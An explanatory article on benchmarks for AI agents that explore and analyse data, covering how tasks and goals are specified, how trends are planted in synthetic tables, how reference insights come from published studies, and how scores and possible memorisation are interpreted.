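# Benchmarks for AI agents that explore and analyse data: building the tasks, stating the goal and reading the scores

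## What these benchmarks ask of an agent

A benchmark for data-analysis agents is a collection of tasks that measures how well a language model can examine data and report what it finds. The model works as an agent, writing code, running it on the data and using the output to choose its next step. Researchers have built many such benchmarks since 2022. They vary widely in difficulty and subject, but the most important difference for interpreting their results is how much of the analysis the task text specifies in advance.

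One task in *InsightBench* (Sahu, Puri and colleagues, 2024) starts from a table of 500 IT incidents, such as server outages and dead printers, with columns for when each incident began, what went wrong and who dealt with it. The agent also receives a goal, such as "Analyze the discrepancy and imbalance in the distribution of incidents assigned across categories". It has to think of its own questions, write Python code to answer them, put each answer into a sentence, and finish with a summary. The authors keep a list of the findings they expect, which the agent never sees. One such list includes "The time to resolution of incidents is increasing over time", which the authors know to be true because they generated the resolution times themselves.

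The parts of this task recur throughout the field. The *goal* is the sentence or two that tells the agent what the analysis is for. An *insight* is one finding about the data, stated in a sentence, and a *reference insight* is a finding that the benchmark's authors expect. A *planted trend* is a pattern that they built into the data. InsightBench has 100 datasets and 475 reference insights, an average of just under five per dataset. Each reference insight comes with a question, the code that answers it and the values of the resulting plot. In ServiceNow's *Insight-Bench* code repository, a run takes a few lines of code, which load a dataset, have the agent return a list of insights and a summary, and compare both with the reference versions. Since two people rarely word a finding identically, the main comparison uses an *LLM judge*, a second language model that scores how well the agent's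 text matches the reference text.

In their survey of the field, *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "agent" for systems that interact with data over multiple steps, where later actions can depend on what earlier ones returned. This excludes a model that answers in one go from a table pasted into its prompt. A model becomes an agent through its *scaffold*, the prompts, tools and control code around it. Because the same model can produce quite different analyses in different scaffolds, a benchmark score always applies to the combination of model and scaffold.

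### How much the agent is told

The most restrictive tasks are closed questions, each with a single correct answer that a program can check. For *InfiAgent-DABench*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write open-ended questions about tables collected from GitHub, then add constraints until each question had only one possible answer. The constraints prescribe methods, workflow or statistical parameters, and the agent must return its result in a set pattern of names and values. The public question set, DAEval, has 257 such questions on 52 files. Hu, Zhao and colleagues closed the questions because GPT-4 agreed with human experts only 67% of the time when they tried using it to mark open answers. But the constraints that make an answer checkable also take decisions away from the agent. If the question already names the statistical test and its parameters, the agent mainly has to write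 code that works.

A closed question can still leave the choice of method to the agent. *Are LLMs Capable of Data-based Statistical and Causal Reasoning?* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces QRData, a set of 411 questions drawn from textbooks, online course material and research datasets. One of them concerns a study of premature infants, some of whom received home visits from specialist doctors. The agent must find the average treatment effect, which is the average difference the visits made to the children's later cognitive test scores. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's is not enough, because the families differed in other ways, and the file has 25 columns of background measurements to account for. The worked solution uses propensity score weighting, which gives children more or less weight so that the visited and unvisited groups resemble each other. It then adds a random,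 irrelevant variable to check that the estimate does not move. The reference answer is 4.02. Any numerical answer within 3% of the reference counts as correct, since reasonable methods give slightly different figures.

*DABstep* (Egg, Iglesias Goyanes and colleagues, 2025) has more than 450 questions drawn from the work of analysts at the payments company Adyen. Each task has a question, guidance on the format of the answer, a set of context files and a difficulty label. For example, the question "Which card scheme had the highest average fraud rate in 2023?" comes with guidance to give the scheme's name. The harder tasks, which make up 84% of the total, include working out how a merchant's fees would change if it switched to another business category. To answer, the agent has to find the relevant rules in a manual, match them against a file of fees, and apply the result to a table of more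 than 100,000 transactions. The agent decides which documents are relevant and what order to work in, but it doesn't choose the question.

The agent only faces that decision when the task supplies a goal instead of a question, as in InsightBench. There, the agent is given a dataset and a goal, and it must work out which questions serve the goal, how to answer them, and which answers belong in the report. Two competent analysts could do this differently. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge this and try to address it by using reference insights that a good agent should discover.

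*DiscoveryBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI and academic partners, also gives the agent a goal, one or more datasets and a description of the data, but its goals are much narrower. It defines a hypothesis as *h* = ψ(*c*, *v*, *r*): under context *c*, variables *v* have relationship *r*. The context is where the claim holds, for instance among men over 30. The variables are the things that interact, and the relationship is how they interact, for instance in inverse proportion. Each goal gives part of the hypothesis, and the agent must find the rest. One goal names socioeconomic status and college completion as the variables and calls for a comparison of women with men, leaving the agent to find the relationship. The expected answer is that the effect is larger for women. The agent must return the most specific hypothesis that the data support.

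*DiscoveryBench* ensures that each goal leads to only one hypothesis, so its tasks are closer to closed questions than the word "goal" suggests. They differ from QRData's in how far the wording of the goal is from the columns of the table. For example, a goal about the spread of introduced plants in Catalonia refers to urban land use, while the dataset has a column for habitat type. The agent has to connect the two, and also recognise that observations from neighbouring places are not independent and need a method that allows for this. QRData's questions are mostly well-defined textbook exercises with numerical or multiple-choice answers, so they require less translation between the question and the data.

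In all the InsightBench and DiscoveryBench tasks, someone has already picked out the right data. *DataClawBench* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the agent a question and access to a large collection of company, industry and policy records, with no hint of which sources matter, no complete description of the columns, and no warning about errors in the data. The answer depends on some subset *R<sub>q</sub>* of the data environment *D*, and the agent must find that subset. One question is whether a certain company's operating revenue in 2022 exceeded that of its whole industry in its province. The arithmetic is a single comparison, but the agent must first find the company's revenue, establish its industry and province, find the industry's total for that province, and notice if the two figures are in different units.

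These benchmarks don't fall on a single scale from least to most open, though, because they are open in different ways. DataClawBench leaves the agent to choose the data but asks questions that each have a unique answer, whereas InsightBench provides the data and leaves the questions open. An agent could be good at handling one kind of openness and poor at the other. The boundary between the groups isn't sharp either. In a table comparing earlier benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues list DABstep as also withholding hints about sources and columns. By their account, DataClawBench and DABstep differ in the prior information they give only on noise, which DABstep either describes or has already cleaned away.

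### The four types of insight in InsightBench

Sahu and colleagues sort their insights into four types, and the incident table can illustrate each of them.

A *descriptive* insight says what happened, such as how the past year's incidents divide among hardware, software and network problems. A *diagnostic* insight says why it happened. *InsightBench* gives the example of a word cloud of the most common words in the incident descriptions, which is a rather weak explanation because a frequent word may have nothing to do with the cause. A shorter account of the benchmark by Sahu, Puri and colleagues, on ServiceNow's website, gives a better example, in which one category of incident has unusually many reports because of a recent staff shortage. A *predictive* insight forecasts what will happen, such as the future volume of incidents based on current trends. A *prescriptive* insight recommends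 an action, such as a strategy for limiting the projected increase.

The four types of insight differ in how fully the data can confirm them. Anyone can check a descriptive insight by counting rows again. A forecast concerns incidents that have not happened yet, and a recommendation depends on budgets, staff and priorities that a table of 500 incidents may not cover, so the reference insights for these types are largely the annotator's judgment. The agents did best on descriptive insights, scoring between 0.52 and 0.62 out of 1, and progressively worse on diagnostic, prescriptive and predictive ones. Prediction and advice may be harder for the models, but they also leave more room for sensible answers that do not match the reference. The scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

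### How AgentPoirot works

Sahu and colleagues built their own agent, AgentPoirot, to test. Its scaffold is simple enough to follow in full, and it shows what "exploring a dataset" involves in practice.

The scaffold first extracts a schema, a compact description of the table. For every column it records the name, the type, the number of distinct values and the number of missing ones. It also records the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of numerical columns, the earliest and latest date in date columns, and the top five distinct values in the rest. A prompt then tells the model to act as the manager of a data science team, gives it the goal and the schema, and requests at most three questions. Each question must ask only one thing and be answerable from the available columns.

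In response to another prompt, the model writes Python code for one of these questions. The code must draw a single simple plot and save the plotted data as text, with at most 50 of the most important points on each axis. The model then uses the output to write a one-sentence answer, which is the insight, and a justification for it.

The model then receives the question it has just answered, the answer, the goal and the schema, and proposes follow-up questions that explore other aspects of the data. According to the paper's appendix, a selection prompt picks the best one, and the scaffold sends it back to the code-writing step to repeat the cycle. Each of the three opening questions gets four follow-ups, which gives (4 + 1) × 3 = 15 insights that the model then summarises.

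The agent chooses what to ask, but the scaffold largely determines how many questions it asks and in what form. The agent aims for fifteen insights regardless of how many things in the table are worth reporting. The scaffold has no step where the model goes back to test an earlier finding or decides that it has seen enough.

The follow-up questions seem to help AgentPoirot find the reference insights. Pandas Agent, a LangChain tool that answers one question about a table at a time, served as a comparison and generated its own series of questions from the goal. Both ran on GPT-4o. One reference insight was that resolution times are rising. Pandas Agent reported that the network team takes longer than other teams, about 1,074 hours on average. That may well be true, and a manager might want to know it, but it doesn't match the reference insight. AgentPoirot reported that the average time had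 risen from 113 hours in January 2023 to about 3,151 hours in June 2024.

It is less clear whether the follow-up questions need to be varied. The authors also tested a version of AgentPoirot, using the open model Llama 3 70B, that could ask only descriptive follow-up questions. The LLM judge's score for individual insights fell only from 0.52 to 0.51, a difference that could easily be chance because the standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.03 to 0.04. The score for summaries fell from 0.33 to 0.28, which is stronger evidence for the authors' conclusion that diverse questions improve performance.

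### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

Statisticians distinguish confirmatory from exploratory analysis. In confirmatory analysis, the analyst starts with a hypothesis, such as that the time to resolve an incident has increased since January 2023, and tests it. In exploratory analysis, the analyst looks at the data to find hypotheses worth considering. Łabędzki, Miziuła and colleagues (2026), in *Business Utility of Large Language Models as Exploratory Data Analysis Agents*, trace exploratory analysis to the statistician John Tukey's 1977 work. They adopt a later account by De Mast and Trip with three steps, in which the analyst describes the data, identifies salient features and interprets them. The result is a set of plausible explanations that deserve further attention but are not yet established.

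The distinction between exploring and confirming matters in practice because someone who asks fifteen questions of the same 500 rows has a fair chance of finding a pattern that arose by chance. The usual remedy is to test the pattern on fresh data. An InsightBench agent has no fresh data, yet it reports what it finds while exploring as confidently as if it had been confirmed. *DiscoveryBench* openly combines exploration and confirmation, defining its subject as the search for hypotheses and their verification using only the supplied data.

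Authors also use "exploratory" to mean different things. In InsightBench it means finding the questions, and in DataClawBench it means finding the data. Some DataClawBench tasks are confirmatory in the statistician's sense, such as verifying whether a company's total assets correlate with its number of patents. Łabędzki and colleagues use the word to mean reconstructing a hidden cause. Their agent receives records from a simulated supply chain in which some producers ship bad batches. The records don't show which batches are bad, so the agent must work back from falling demand and sales to the producers and goods responsible. They argue that no earlier benchmark they reviewed is devoted to all three steps of exploration. That may be right, but their own task is exploratory only in how the agent reaches the answer. The agent is told what kind of cause to look for, and it must produce a list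 of supplier–product pairs for which the correct answer is known.

### From code completion to agents

Before language models, programs automated this work by producing standard statistical profiles of a table or by searching for the best predictive model on data someone had already cleaned. The first benchmarks for language models tested programming. For DS-1000, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) adapted 451 problems from the programming forum StackOverflow into 1,000 exercises. The model fills in a missing piece of code, on average under four lines in the reference solution, and test cases check the result. The best model at the time scored 43.3%. In January 2024, Hu and colleagues objected that completing a snippet involves no planning or debugging, and presented DAEval as, to their knowledge, the first benchmark for data-analysis agents. DAEval soon stopped being difficult. *Data Interpreter*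 (2024) describes a scaffold that raised GPT-4o's score on it from 75.92% to 94.93%. QRData, DiscoveryBench and InsightBench also appeared in 2024, moving towards harder statistics and more open goals, and DABstep added company manuals in June 2025. A survey table by Łabędzki and colleagues also lists InsightEval, a benchmark for insight discovery from November 2025, and DAComp, which appeared a month later and mixes exactly checkable tasks with open-ended analysis. In DataClawBench and the supply-chain simulation, both from 2026, the agent has to find its evidence among unsorted, unlabelled records.

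## Planting trends in synthetic data

Nobody has a complete list of the true findings in a real dataset to compare an agent's findings with. A good analyst might write down twenty true things about a company's sales records and still miss one. If an agent reports the one the analyst missed, the people running the benchmark can't tell whether it is correct without redoing the analysis. Planting a trend in synthetic data solves part of this problem, because the benchmark's designers then know at least one finding that a good agent should make. They can also choose how strong the trend is and how well hidden it is.

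### Capture the Flag

In *Capture the Flag*, Laradji, Taslakian and colleagues (2023) planted patterns in a real table of Adidas sales in the United States, which has 14 columns and 9,652 rows of daily figures. Each planted pattern, or *flag*, is a deliberate change that makes the data differ from what an informed reader would expect. They took the name from computer security competitions, where contestants hunt for vulnerabilities that the organisers have hidden in software. All nine researchers later worked on InsightBench, which applies the same idea on a larger scale.

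A good flag was meant to have a plausible explanation in context and to require some background knowledge to spot. A date of 31 February fails because it has no bearing on any decision. Swimwear sales that are higher in January than in June would pass, because a marketing campaign could explain them and only someone who knows when most people buy swimsuits would find them odd.

The Adidas table received three flags:

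- Every retailer in Arizona has a profit margin of about 0.1%.
- Alaska has higher total sales than California.
- On one day, one retailer in Los Angeles sells an enormous quantity of men's footwear.

An agent has to combine the rows to a different degree to notice each of these. Each Alaskan sale can look ordinary, so the agent can spot the Alaska flag only by adding up sales by state and considering how few people live there. The footwear flag is a single day's trading by one retailer, so an agent that only looks at state or monthly totals may see a large number without finding out where it comes from. The Arizona margins are visible in individual rows, but the agent has to group the rows by state to learn that the problem affects every retailer there and none elsewhere.

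Laradji and colleagues made a separate copy of the data for each flag, cut to 1,000 rows, and tried two agents. Their Aggregator agent prepared 20 summaries of the table and then read them 50 rows at a time, relying on the model's general knowledge to notice anything strange. It ranked all three flags among its top five insights. Their Explorer agent asked broad questions and answered them with code, much as AgentPoirot does, and it missed the footwear flag. The Aggregator reported that flag as 8,000,000 units in a single row, while the highest figure it reported elsewhere was 7,500. An agent can evidently miss a very large anomaly if it asks no questions about individual rows.

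The Explorer got credit for finding the Arizona flag by reporting that Kohl's, a department store chain, had a margin of 0.001% on online sales. This finding doesn't mention Arizona, and the figure looks like a misreading of the decimal 0.001, which is 0.1%. Even when evaluators know exactly what they planted, they still have to decide how closely a finding must match it to count.

People who build software for human analysts had used planted stories well before this. *VAST 2006 Contest* (Grinstein, O'Connell and colleagues) describes a competition to find political wrongdoing in the invented town of Alderwood. The data came from a project at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, whose researchers wrote scenarios around an invented threat, turned them into data and embedded this in other data (Whiting, Haack and Varley, 2008, *Creating realistic, scenario-based synthetic data for test and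 evaluation*). *Evaluating Visual Analytics at the 2007 VAST Symposium Contest* (Plaisant, Grinstein and colleagues, 2008) reports that the organisers of the following year's contest spread several plots across 1,500 synthetic news stories, along with blog excerpts, pictures and small databases. Because the organisers knew the plots, they could score accuracy with a formula. Contestants earned credit for each plotter they named and each bystander they recognised as innocent, and lost half a point for each person they missed or wrongly accused.

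### How InsightBench builds a dataset

Capture the Flag altered a real table. For InsightBench, Sahu and colleagues kept only the structure of real tables and generated all the entries, 500 rows for each of the 100 datasets. They worked in four stages.

They began by choosing a table from ServiceNow's business software, such as the one for incidents, employees, expenses, hardware or company goals. They exported its list of columns from a demonstration copy and kept only those in which they could plant a realistic trend. This keeps the tables manageable, but it also means the agent has less need to decide which columns to ignore, which is a good part of exploring an unfamiliar table.

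Next they formulated the trend. They call the columns that carry it *controllable*, and they fill them using a mathematical rule. For the incident table with rising resolution times, the rule is

TTR = 1 + slope × (opening date − start date)

where TTR is the time to resolution and the start date is the first day the data cover. If the rule counts in days and the slope is 0.1, an incident from the first day takes one day to resolve and an incident from day 100 takes 11. Raising the slope makes the trend steeper, which the authors used in a separate experiment on how obvious a trend must be before agents notice it. Other datasets have quite different patterns. In one, managers in the IT department have an average of 50.5 people reporting to them, against 8.8 to 13.0 in other departments. In another, cheaper expense claims take longer to process than expensive ones. The authors themselves call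 this counter-intuitive, which is useful in a planted trend, because an agent that relies on common sense instead of the data will get it wrong.

The third stage fills in the remaining columns. Each incident's closing date follows from its opening date and resolution time. For the *non-controllable* columns, which carry no planted trend, a Python program draws identifiers, categories, dates and status codes at random from lists of plausible values, with some values weighted to be more common. A language model such as GPT-4 writes the free text, for instance a short description of a fault that suits the incident's category.

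Finally, an expert annotator writes the reference notebook, a document of text and runnable code. It begins with an overview of the dataset and the goal, works through a series of questions that each build on the one before, and ends with a summary and some recommended actions. Twenty volunteers with basic data science skills checked the notebooks and rated them 4 out of 5 on average, but Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *InsightEval*, later found many errors in the benchmark.

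Not all of the 475 reference insights in these notebooks are planted trends. One is that goal priorities in the Finance department follow a uniform distribution, for which AgentPoirot found counts of 58, 52, 52 and 51. A program that picks each priority with equal probability would produce similar counts. The insight is true, but it probably describes the generator's default behaviour rather than something a manager would need to know.

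### DiscoveryBench's trees of variables

InsightBench's annotators designed their patterns by hand. A language model designed the patterns for the synthetic part of DiscoveryBench, which has 903 tasks across 48 domains, from marine biology to steampunk culture.

The model first proposes a hypothesis in one of these domains and the target variable it explains. It then generates the variables needed to explain the target, giving each a column name, a description and a range of values. It also writes an expression in pandas, the usual Python library for tables, that computes the target from these variables. Each new variable can become a target in turn, with its own variables and expression, which produces a tree with the main target at the root.

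In one of the paper's examples, a galaxy's visibility depends on its distance from Earth and its colour, and its colour depends on its size and the density of its stars. Size, density and distance are the leaves of this tree because they don't depend on anything else in it. The program draws random values for the leaves, then runs the expressions up the tree, computing colour from size and density, then visibility from colour and distance. If an expression fails to run, the model gets the error message and tries again.

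The model also generates distractor columns, which are in the same table but not in the tree. The program then adds noise to some values and deletes others, to imitate the flaws of collected data. It treats each value separately, so most of every row stays intact.

The tree lets the authors set the difficulty without changing the underlying truth. If the table includes a column for colour, the agent can relate visibility to colour directly. Without that column, it has to find that visibility depends on size and density, with nothing in the table to show how they are connected. The authors hide only columns between the root and the leaves. They tag each task with a difficulty from 1 to 4, based on the length of the path between the target and the variables the agent can see.

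The scores give mixed support to the claim in *DiscoveryBench* that models perform similarly on the synthetic tasks and on those from published studies, which would mean that the synthetic tasks capture the complexity of real work. When GPT-4o wrote all its code in one go, it scored 15.5 out of 100 on the real tasks and 14.1 on the synthetic ones. In a more elaborate scaffold called DataVoyager, the same model scored 15.4 on the real tasks and 5.7 on the synthetic ones. Two sets of tasks can also have the same average score for different reasons. Scores generally fell as the trees grew taller, which is better evidence for the synthetic tasks because it suggests that the number of steps affects difficulty as intended.

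### A worked example

A small incident table can combine the two approaches. Suppose a company's service desk has a constant 120 open incidents, shared equally among its technicians, and an incident takes longer to resolve when each technician has more of them. Two rules are enough:

open incidents per technician = 120 ÷ technicians

hours to resolve = 4 + 2 × open incidents per technician

The number of technicians is then two steps away from the resolution time. The table can have a distractor column for the number of laptops the company has issued, which grows by 20 a month and has no effect on anything.

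| Month | Technicians | Open incidents per technician | Hours to resolve | Laptops issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 10 | 24 | 200 |
| February | 10 | 12 | 28 | 220 |
| March | 8 | 15 | 34 | 240 |
| April | 10 | 12 | 28 | 260 |
| May | 6 | 20 | 44 | 280 |
| June | 5 | 24 | 52 | 300 |

The agent would see individual incidents instead of this monthly summary, perhaps 50 from each month, with a few hours of random variation added to each resolution time and some values missing. If the variation has a standard deviation of 5 hours, the average of 50 incidents will usually be within about an hour and a half of the figure in the table, so the pattern will still be visible.

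Over the six months, resolution time has a correlation of 0.90 with the number of laptops and −0.97 with the number of technicians, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect correlation. The two are almost equally strong, so an agent that only compares trends could easily blame the laptops. The author included April to help the agent tell the two explanations apart. In that month the company takes on two more technicians and resolution gets faster, even though the number of laptops keeps rising. If the company had lost technicians every month, the agent would have had little basis for preferring one explanation to the other, and it would be unfair to expect it to find the one the author had written into the data.

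The reference insights could be:

1. The average time to resolve an incident rose from about 24 hours in January to about 52 in June, with a dip in April. (Descriptive)
2. Each additional open incident per technician adds about two hours to the resolution time. (Diagnostic)
3. The slowdown follows the fall in the number of technicians from 12 to 5, and it briefly reversed when their number rose in April. (Diagnostic)
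4. With four technicians, the average would rise to about 64 hours. (Predictive)
5. Returning to ten technicians should bring the average back to about 28 hours. (Prescriptive)

The author can make the task harder by deleting the column for open incidents per technician. This removes the second insight from the list, and the agent has to relate the resolution time directly to the number of technicians. That relationship is a curve, because losing one technician out of six increases the resolution time more than losing one out of twelve.

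The last two insights show an advantage of writing the rules oneself. In a real table they would be matters of opinion, but here the author can put four or ten technicians into the formulas and calculate the answer. InsightBench's rule for resolution times doesn't allow this, because it makes them depend only on the date. Incidents in a dataset made with that rule take longer simply because they happen later, so the data contain no underlying cause for an agent to find.

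### What surrounds the planted trend

Filling each of the other columns separately leaves a table with very few patterns besides the planted trend. In the InsightBench incident data, one agent found an average resolution time of 1,677 hours for critical incidents, 1,555 for high-priority ones and 1,584 for moderate ones. A real service desk would presumably deal with critical incidents first. The published rule does not use priority, and differences of this size are about what chance would produce. An agent could do well on such a table by searching every pair of columns for a strong relationship, since the planted one may be the only one. In real company records, the same search would turn up dozens of relationships, most of them obvious or useless.

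One remedy is to return to altering real tables, as Capture the Flag did, but with stricter checks. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) adds patterns to public datasets on subjects such as bike rentals and house prices, so that the existing correlations remain as background. One pattern is an inverted U, in which the outcome is highest at a middle value of a column and falls on both sides. Once this pattern is added, a separate program sorts the rows into five equal groups by that column. It accepts the table only if one group clearly has the highest average outcome, that group contains the intended peak, and the averages rise and then fall. This excludes tables in which the existing data obscure the new pattern or make the answer ambiguous.

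Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, correctly answered 83.8% of SleuthBench's questions about faults in the data but only 41.9% of those about how columns affect the outcome. When Jia and colleagues gave them a set of ready-made statistics and fitted curves, the second figure rose to 68.0%. This suggests that much of the difficulty is in searching through the possible relationships. The experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from the real background data, because there was no matching set of fully synthetic tables.

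*Searching for What Matters* (2026), from researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon, keeps less of the original data but builds more structure around the planted patterns. Its benchmark, OpenHypBench, has 15 tables, each with 53 to 65 columns and at least a million rows. The columns have the names and typical values of real ones, but the relationships between them come from a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that computes each variable from its causes and some random variation. Some columns are decoys, which are correlated with a column that affects the outcome because they share a cause with it, but have no effect on the outcome themselves.

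### Regularities that give the pattern away

A generator also leaves traces that an agent could learn to recognise, such as an unnaturally even trend. AgentPoirot found that average resolution times rose from about 113 hours in January 2023 to about 3,151 in June 2024. If the data start on 1 January 2023 and the rule counts in days with a slope of 0.245, the rule gives averages of about 112 and 3,149 hours for those two months, both within two hours of the reported figures. A real service desk would not slow down so evenly, and someone would intervene before the average incident took 131 days to resolve. A model that had seen many such tables could learn to check for a linear trend over time before looking for anything else.

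Adding noise helps only up to a point. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a simulator for training agents to find causes, sets three requirements for a planted signal. The agent must be able to recover it from the data, simple pattern-matching must not be enough to find it, and the surrounding data must be realistic. These requirements conflict because a signal faint enough to avoid easy detection may also be too faint to recover. *TRACE* therefore generates many varied cases and uses a checking program to keep only the suitable ones. The program is given the true cause but otherwise reads only the data that the agent will see, and it confirms that the signal is detectable and stronger than any misleading one.

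That last condition is reasonable, but if the checker only accepts cases in which the true cause leaves the strongest signal, an agent that always picks the strongest signal will do well. The validator in SleuthBench applies a similar condition to some of its patterns. In real data the strongest relationship is often misleading, so an agent could learn a habit from these benchmarks that would lead it to wrong conclusions elsewhere.

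Using language models to choose the patterns may introduce a further bias. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the candidate mechanisms for OpenHypBench, and a language model generated the hypotheses in the synthetic half of DiscoveryBench. An agent that runs on a similar model may rate the same ideas as plausible and test them first. Generating fresh tables with a new random seed, as Jia and colleagues recommend, prevents a model from memorising particular answers, but it doesn't change the kinds of pattern the generator produces.

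### True findings that nobody planted

Planting guarantees that the reference insights are true, but the data can also contain patterns that nobody planted. In a table of ten unrelated columns, there are 45 pairs, and about two of them will appear related by chance at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An agent that reports one of these pairs has described the rows correctly, although the relationship would vanish if the program generated another 500 rows. Whether this should count as a mistake is debatable. A manager who wants to know what happened last year may need only an accurate description of last year's rows, but one planning for next year would be misled.

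When trends are planted in a real table, agents can also find real patterns that were already there. The Aggregator agent in Capture the Flag noticed that West Gear, a little-known retailer, sold nearly as much as Amazon. The Explorer reported that all product categories had their highest sales in January. It also found no 2021 sales for Sports Direct, which might reflect the retailer's actual sales or might only result from cutting the table to 1,000 rows. Laradji and colleagues considered some of these findings relevant but left the handling of naturally occurring flags to later work. InsightBench didn't resolve the problem. As Zhu and colleagues point out, its scoring gives no credit for valid insights that aren't on its list.

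The best answer so far is to test an agent's claims with the generator itself. In OpenHypBench, an agent might claim that customers are six percentage points more likely to leave once more than 47 days have passed since their last purchase. To test this, the evaluation program sets the number of days to a value on one side of 47 and then on the other, recalculates everything that depends on it for 60,000 simulated customers, and compares how many leave. If the direction and conditions are right and the size of the effect is within 10% of the claim, the finding counts towards the agent's precision even if nobody planted it. The paper's own agent, HypAgent, achieved a precision of 0.47 and recovered 51% of the planted mechanisms. In many of its failures, it had found a relevant column but described the relationship wrongly.

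This is possible only because the benchmark's data is entirely synthetic. Nobody can rerun Adidas's sales with a different retailer in Los Angeles, so a benchmark that alters a real table has a realistic background but no comparable way to check unexpected claims about it. The method also covers only claims about what affects a chosen outcome. It would not cover a plain description, such as West Gear matching Amazon, even though that might be the most useful finding in a report.

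### More than one cause

Most of the planted trends described so far have a single cause that can be stated in one sentence. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that their planted trends may not capture the full complexity of company data. In a real company, resolution times might rise because two technicians left, a software update failed and staff began recording minor faults they used to ignore. These causes would overlap, and some would leave no trace in the table.

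Newer generators can reproduce part of this. OpenHypBench plants an average of 23 mechanisms in each table, so an agent that finds one strong effect still has most of them left to find. Some mechanisms apply only to one group of customers, and some produce a *Simpson's reversal*, in which a relationship that holds within every group changes direction when the groups are combined.

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) adds causes that the agent can't observe. In one example, a subsidy and the permeability of the soil determine whether farmers irrigate their fields. Permeability also affects erosion directly, but it isn't measured, so comparing irrigated fields with unirrigated ones mixes the effect of the water with the effect of the soil. Some tasks also replace an important column with several noisy measurements of it and supply the true values for only a few rows. In others, no amount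 of data of this kind would reveal the effect, and the correct response is to decline to estimate it. A conventional planted trend can't test whether an agent will decline, because there is always a trend to find.

GPT-6 Astra passed an average of 96.1% of the 34 pass-or-fail tasks in the main CausalDS exam, well ahead of the other models. Hidden causes alone are evidently no longer enough to make the strongest model fail, but each task comes with a short story that describes what affects what, including the unmeasured causes. An agent analysing a real incident table would have to work out for itself that such a cause might exist.

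## Taking the reference answers from real data and published studies

Benchmark designers can also use real data instead of planting a trend, and treat a finding that a researcher or analyst has already made as the correct answer. The agent then has to deal with the gaps, errors and complicated relationships in actual records. But nobody wrote the rules that produced those records, so the designers only know what a competent person concluded from them. That conclusion could be wrong, or one of several reasonable ones.

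### The work of replicating a study

The 264 real tasks in *DiscoveryBench* come from more than 20 published papers, which its authors found in two ways. First, they started from well-known public data, such as the National Longitudinal Surveys of Americans' working lives, the Global Biodiversity Information Facility's records of species, and the World Bank's open data. They looked for papers that used these sources and described their methods in detail, then tried to reproduce each analysis in Python. A paper on the longitudinal surveys took 15 to 40 person-hours. The biodiversity data took up to 90 hours because the work required specialist knowledge and tools. About 30% of the attempts failed.

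The second way was to start from published code. Of 785 entries reviewed in Zenodo, an open research repository, over 85% had no code, had code that was hard to translate into Python, or relied on data that wasn't open. Only three of the 14 shortlisted repositories passed all the checks.

The studies selected this way are not typical of science as a whole. They have open data, clear descriptions and methods that an outsider could rebuild in a couple of weeks at most. The benchmark also excludes forecasting, simulation and specialised models, such as those for the spread of infections, because they took too long to replicate. This removed more natural science than social science. Nearly half of the source works are in the humanities, mostly archaeology, and only two are in biology.

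Each replicated study can supply several tasks, which spreads out the work of replicating it. The benchmark authors hid different parts of the same hypothesis to make different goals, and they gave some tasks an easy and a hard version. For example, the easy version might include each person's body mass index, while the hard one has only height and weight. They also added unreported hypotheses that they came across while rebuilding an analysis. A model can't have read these in the original paper, but they rest on the benchmark authors' own analysis and haven't had the same scrutiny as a published result.

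Planting answers in synthetic data takes much less effort than taking them from published studies, once the generator works. Adding a hundred tasks to the synthetic half of DiscoveryBench, for example, would not require anyone to replicate another hundred analyses.

### Whether the agent already knows the answer

A model may have read a published finding during training. Llama 3, for instance, scored about as well on DiscoveryBench's real tasks without the data as with it. A newly generated dataset avoids this problem, at least until someone puts its answers online.

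*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the effect of memory. Its agents try to rediscover published results, mostly about the behaviour of language models. They design experiments, run them on language models, and draw conclusions from the data they produce, whereas the agents in DiscoveryBench analyse a fixed table.

The core set has 30 tasks, each from a different paper. GPT-5 Pro arranges the paper's questions into a tree, with the broadest at the top and specific experiments at the bottom. Researchers then choose an experiment behind one of the paper's main figures or tables and give the agent the question one level above it. They also tell the agent which datasets and evaluation criteria to use, but not the original method or conclusion. In one task, the agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information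 appears in a long prompt. The published answer is a U-shaped curve, with the highest accuracy when the information is at the beginning or end.

A language model then splits the agent's conclusion and the published one into individual claims and compares them. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's claims that match the paper with the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100. Most of these runs are from August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

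Agents did worst when the experiment needed a careful control. In one study of racial bias in medical predictions, the original researchers removed all signs of race from patients' notes before adding back a single race label. All four agents skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race, and two of them scored zero.

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation by comparing papers published before and after each model's training cutoff, the date when its training data end. They did this separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, in case the older papers were easier. Both models ran in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold.

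| Model | Difficulty | F1 before cutoff (tasks) | F1 after cutoff (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

If the models were relying on memory, they should do better on the older papers. They did better in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three. The authors conclude that there is no strong sign of contamination, but acknowledge that the samples are small. Their conclusion is fair, but the test could easily miss a real effect. GPT-5's 21-point advantage on older medium tasks has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could be due to chance or to a large benefit from memory. When the authors added ten tasks on computer vision and neural networks,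 the gap fell to 7 points.

They also argue that an agent that has memorised a paper must still write working code and draw its conclusion from the output. This limits the benefit of memorisation but doesn't remove it. An agent that has memorised the U-shaped curve can choose the right experiment and keep looking if its first attempt produces a straight line.

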